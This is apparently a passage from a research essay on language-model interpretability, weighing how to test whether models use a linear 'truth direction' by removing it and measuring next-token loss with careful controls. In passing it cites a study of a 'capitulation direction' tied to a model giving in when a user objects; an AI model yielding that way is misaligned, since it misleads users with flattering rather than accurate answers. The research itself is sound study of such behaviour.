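Adding a direction can't fully show that a model uses the signal, because adding it may create an effect that the signal doesn't normally have. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) therefore treats the effects of adding and removing a direction as separate properties, and cites earlier work in which an intervention changed a model's output through a normally dormant pathway. Removing the direction tests more directly whether the model needs the signal.

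The most informative experiment on why models come to track truth would remove a truth direction from a pretrained model and measure the change in next-token loss on ordinary text. No published study appears to have done this. Ying and colleagues removed truth directions from the activations they gave to probes, but did not run the model without them. Sadeghi and Becker measured effects on ordinary text, but they added directions rather than removing them, and deliberately kept those effects the same.

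Related work shows how such a test could mislead. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a different direction from several models, most of the damage to ordinary prediction came from removing it at the first token of a passage. The text has not stated anything by then, so damage from removing a truth direction there could have nothing to do with truth. In that experiment, the damage was greatest in models where the direction lay close to those along which ordinary activations vary most. A fair test would leave the first token alone and compare the effect of removing the truth direction with that of removing random directions along which ordinary activations vary equally.

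The expected effect is also tiny. If a truth signal saves 0.2 bits on one token in every 1,000, removing it would raise the average loss by 0.0002 bits. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, an intervention that spared only the positions with unusually large activations still raised one small model's loss by about 0.28 bits per token, nearly 1,400 times as much. Researchers would have to measure the loss separately on passages that depend on whether an earlier claim was true, such as experimental results or corrections of errors.

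They would also have to remove the signal completely. In the two-number example, removing the best probe's direction leaves the average of the two numbers, which still depends partly on truth. Ying and colleagues found five general truth directions at right angles to one another, all of which separated true from false well, so a model that lost one might rely on the others. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a thorough way to remove a direction, in this case one linked to giving in when a user objects. The researchers removed it at three points in every layer so that later layers could not restore it. As a check, they also removed a direction that had failed their earlier tests, whose removal should have no effect.

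If removing the signal raised the pretrained model's loss only on passages that depend on truth, the model would be using the signal for prediction, as we would expect if the signal developed because it helps prediction. If removal made a finetuned model's answers worse but left the pretrained model's loss unchanged, finetuning would probably have led the model to use a signal that began as a by-product. No change in either model would suggest that the signal is unused or that the models have another copy of it.

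A rise in loss alone wouldn't show whether the signal follows truth or acceptance, because removing either kind of signal could raise it. The kind of text affected would help to distinguish them. In the earlier made-up example, the loss should rise more in laboratory reports if the signal follows truth, and more in forum posts if it follows acceptance. But laboratory reports might simply be more sensitive to any interference. To check, researchers would need to remove a matched acceptability direction, fitted on true statements that differ in how welcome they are. That should raise the loss more in forum posts. If removing either direction raised the loss equally in both kinds of text, even after careful attempts to separate the two directions, the model might have a single signal for both properties, which is the case Harding calls indeterminate.
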